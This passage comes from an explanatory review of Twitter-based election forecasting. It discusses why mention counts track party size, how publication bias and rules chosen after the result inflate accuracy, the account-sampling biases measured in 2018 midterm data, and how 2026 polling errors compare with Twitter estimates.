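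DiGrazia and colleagues offered two explanations for their result. One, similar to Gelman's, is that people bother to attack a candidate they dislike if that candidate might win. The other is based on language research that found people use a word more often when it has pleasant associations for them, so frequent mentions of a candidate would be a sign of liking. The study could not distinguish between the two because it did not measure tone.

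Other results favour the attention explanation. In Ireland, a party's share of the negative tweets predicted its vote nearly as well as its share of the positive ones. In the Dutch elections, parties with a higher proportion of critical tweets tended to win more votes. Neither pattern makes much sense if people mainly mention the parties they like. The attention explanation provides the causal link that Jungherr and colleagues found lacking in the Munich study, but the link runs from a party's size to the tweets about it, and those tweets need not express anyone's voting intention.

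It may also explain why sentiment gave only slightly better estimates than counts of mentions in Ireland. Bermingham and Smeaton thought the number of tweets about a party might simply reflect its popularity, while their tone often reflects a reaction to that day's news. They found it hard to separate such reactions from a lasting preference.

### Selective publication and choices made after the result

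The errors in the table probably make the methods look better than they are, because researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures. Suppose 16 teams each use a method no better than a coin toss to predict four two-candidate races. Each team has a one in 16 chance of getting all four right, so on average one team will. If only that team publishes, readers see a method with a perfect record.

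Gayo-Avello warned in 2012 that this "file drawer" effect also discourages critics, since published successes put the burden of proof on anyone who reports a failure. He had found no paper that predicted a future result. Five years later, Phillips and colleagues acknowledged that they also could not assess unpublished work in their review.

A team that publishes all its results can still mislead itself if it chooses its rules after the election. These rules cover when to start collecting tweets, which parties to include, which tweets to drop and what counts as positive. The studies in the meta-analysis used collection periods ranging from one week to three years. In Ireland, the choice of campaign tweets alone changed the mention count's error by almost four points. Bermingham and Smeaton published all their variants, so readers can see the range of results. If they had reported only the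 best one, its accuracy would have seemed to come entirely from the method, when it came partly from a lucky choice of period.

This can happen even when researchers are honest. When an estimate is poor, they look for a mistake in the data and usually find one, but they seldom look when the estimate is good.

A forecast published in advance avoids the problem, as the 2015 British forecast shows. Before presenting its own numbers, *140 Characters to Victory?* reviewed earlier studies and concluded that they gave grounds for expecting Twitter to be useful, with some corrections. That was a fair reading of the published work, but the forecast missed by 4.3 points, more than most of the errors on which the paper had based that conclusion.

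### Who writes the tweets

All these estimates also depend on who was tweeting. Of the early studies in the meta-analysis, only those on the 2008 American election and on Singapore limited their data to users in the places holding the election. According to Gayo-Avello, none removed spam, propaganda or automated accounts.

Yang, Hui and Menczer (2020), in *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations*, measured how much such choices matter. They collected about 60 million tweets with hashtags connected to the 2018 American midterms, posted by 3.5 million accounts. To find people who had voted, they looked for the hashtag #ivoted on election day and manually checked 13,084 tweets with pictures. In most of the pictures they accepted, someone was wearing an "I Voted" sticker. This gave them 8,092 likely voters.

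They compared these voters with two other groups of the same size. They chose the first group by drawing accounts at random and the second by drawing tweets at random and taking the accounts behind them, so an account with 500 tweets was 500 times as likely to appear in the second group as an account with one. Counting tweets instead of people gives accounts the same unequal weight.

Over 65% of the accounts drawn by tweet had posted more than 100 tweets about the election, compared with 12% or less in the other groups. The accounts drawn by tweet also behaved more like automated accounts and more often deleted tweets in bulk, and over 70% of them had shared at least one link to a site that researchers consider unreliable. Most importantly for an election estimate, they included more conservatives than liberals, while the likely voters leaned left and the randomly drawn accounts were fairly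 evenly spread.

A sentiment program would not have revealed any of this. Yang and colleagues scored the tweets with a polarity lexicon and found much the same mix of positive and negative wording in every group.

Counting each account once is an improvement, but it doesn't produce a sample of voters. By January 2019, randomly drawn accounts had become inaccessible more often than those in any other group, mostly because Twitter had suspended them, the researchers assumed. The voters who posted photographs of themselves with stickers aren't typical either, since many people would never post a photograph of themselves after voting.

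Gayo-Avello thought that sentiment analysis could probably be improved and that correcting for age or sex was at least conceivable. He doubted that researchers could ever use Twitter data alone to correct for the absence of people who choose not to discuss politics in public.

The sample is also harder to examine now because Yang and colleagues used the free access to tweets that Twitter, now X, withdrew in 2023.

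### How accurate polls are now

Polls have been inaccurate in some years since the elections in the table, including 2026. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026), written for the Pew Research Center, compared final polling averages with nearly complete results from 27 races for senator or governor in November's US midterms. The polls had correctly indicated Democratic gains but understated them, most of all in Texas and Georgia. A local news report on the first version of this analysis, *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026), gives the average gap as about four points. Democrats beat their polls by at least two points in 23 of the 27 races.

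Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, found a similar miss of 3.5 points when also including House races and the national House vote. The typical miss since 1998 has been about 2.8 points, and only 2020, 1998 and 2016 were worse than 2026.

These figures measure the error in one candidate's lead over the other, which is about twice the error in each candidate's share. If a poll has two candidates level at 48% and one wins by 50% to 46%, the lead is off by four points and each share by two. Measured by share, as the Twitter estimates are, the polls of 2026 were off by roughly two points and those of a typical year by about 1.4.

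Single polls vary more than averages. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) ranked five organisations' final polls in the six Senate contests rated closest before the vote. *The New York Times* and Siena came first, with an average error of 2.1 points on the lead, and Emerson came last with 7.15, though it had polled only four of the six races. These errors equal about one point and three and a half points of vote share. Emerson's error was still less than half that of the sentiment estimates for the 2010 Senate races, although comparisons between different elections can only be rough.

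Polls suffer from self-selection too. Keeter notes that Democratic supporters were more willing to answer surveys in 2026. But a pollster can ask people how they voted last time and whether they will vote again, and check the answers against known results. Morris did this in his own polls. Among respondents who said they would definitely vote, Kamala Harris had beaten Donald Trump by 5.2 points in 2024, almost the same as her margin among people who turned out in 2026. These respondents favoured the Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the expected result of 14. He concluded that his sample was sound and that most of the error in national polls came from pollsters' assumptions about who would turn out. He added that the check would miss some problems, for instance if Trump voters who had switched sides were avoiding surveys. Researchers working from tweets usually cannot make this check because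 they don't know how the users voted before or whether they intend to vote.
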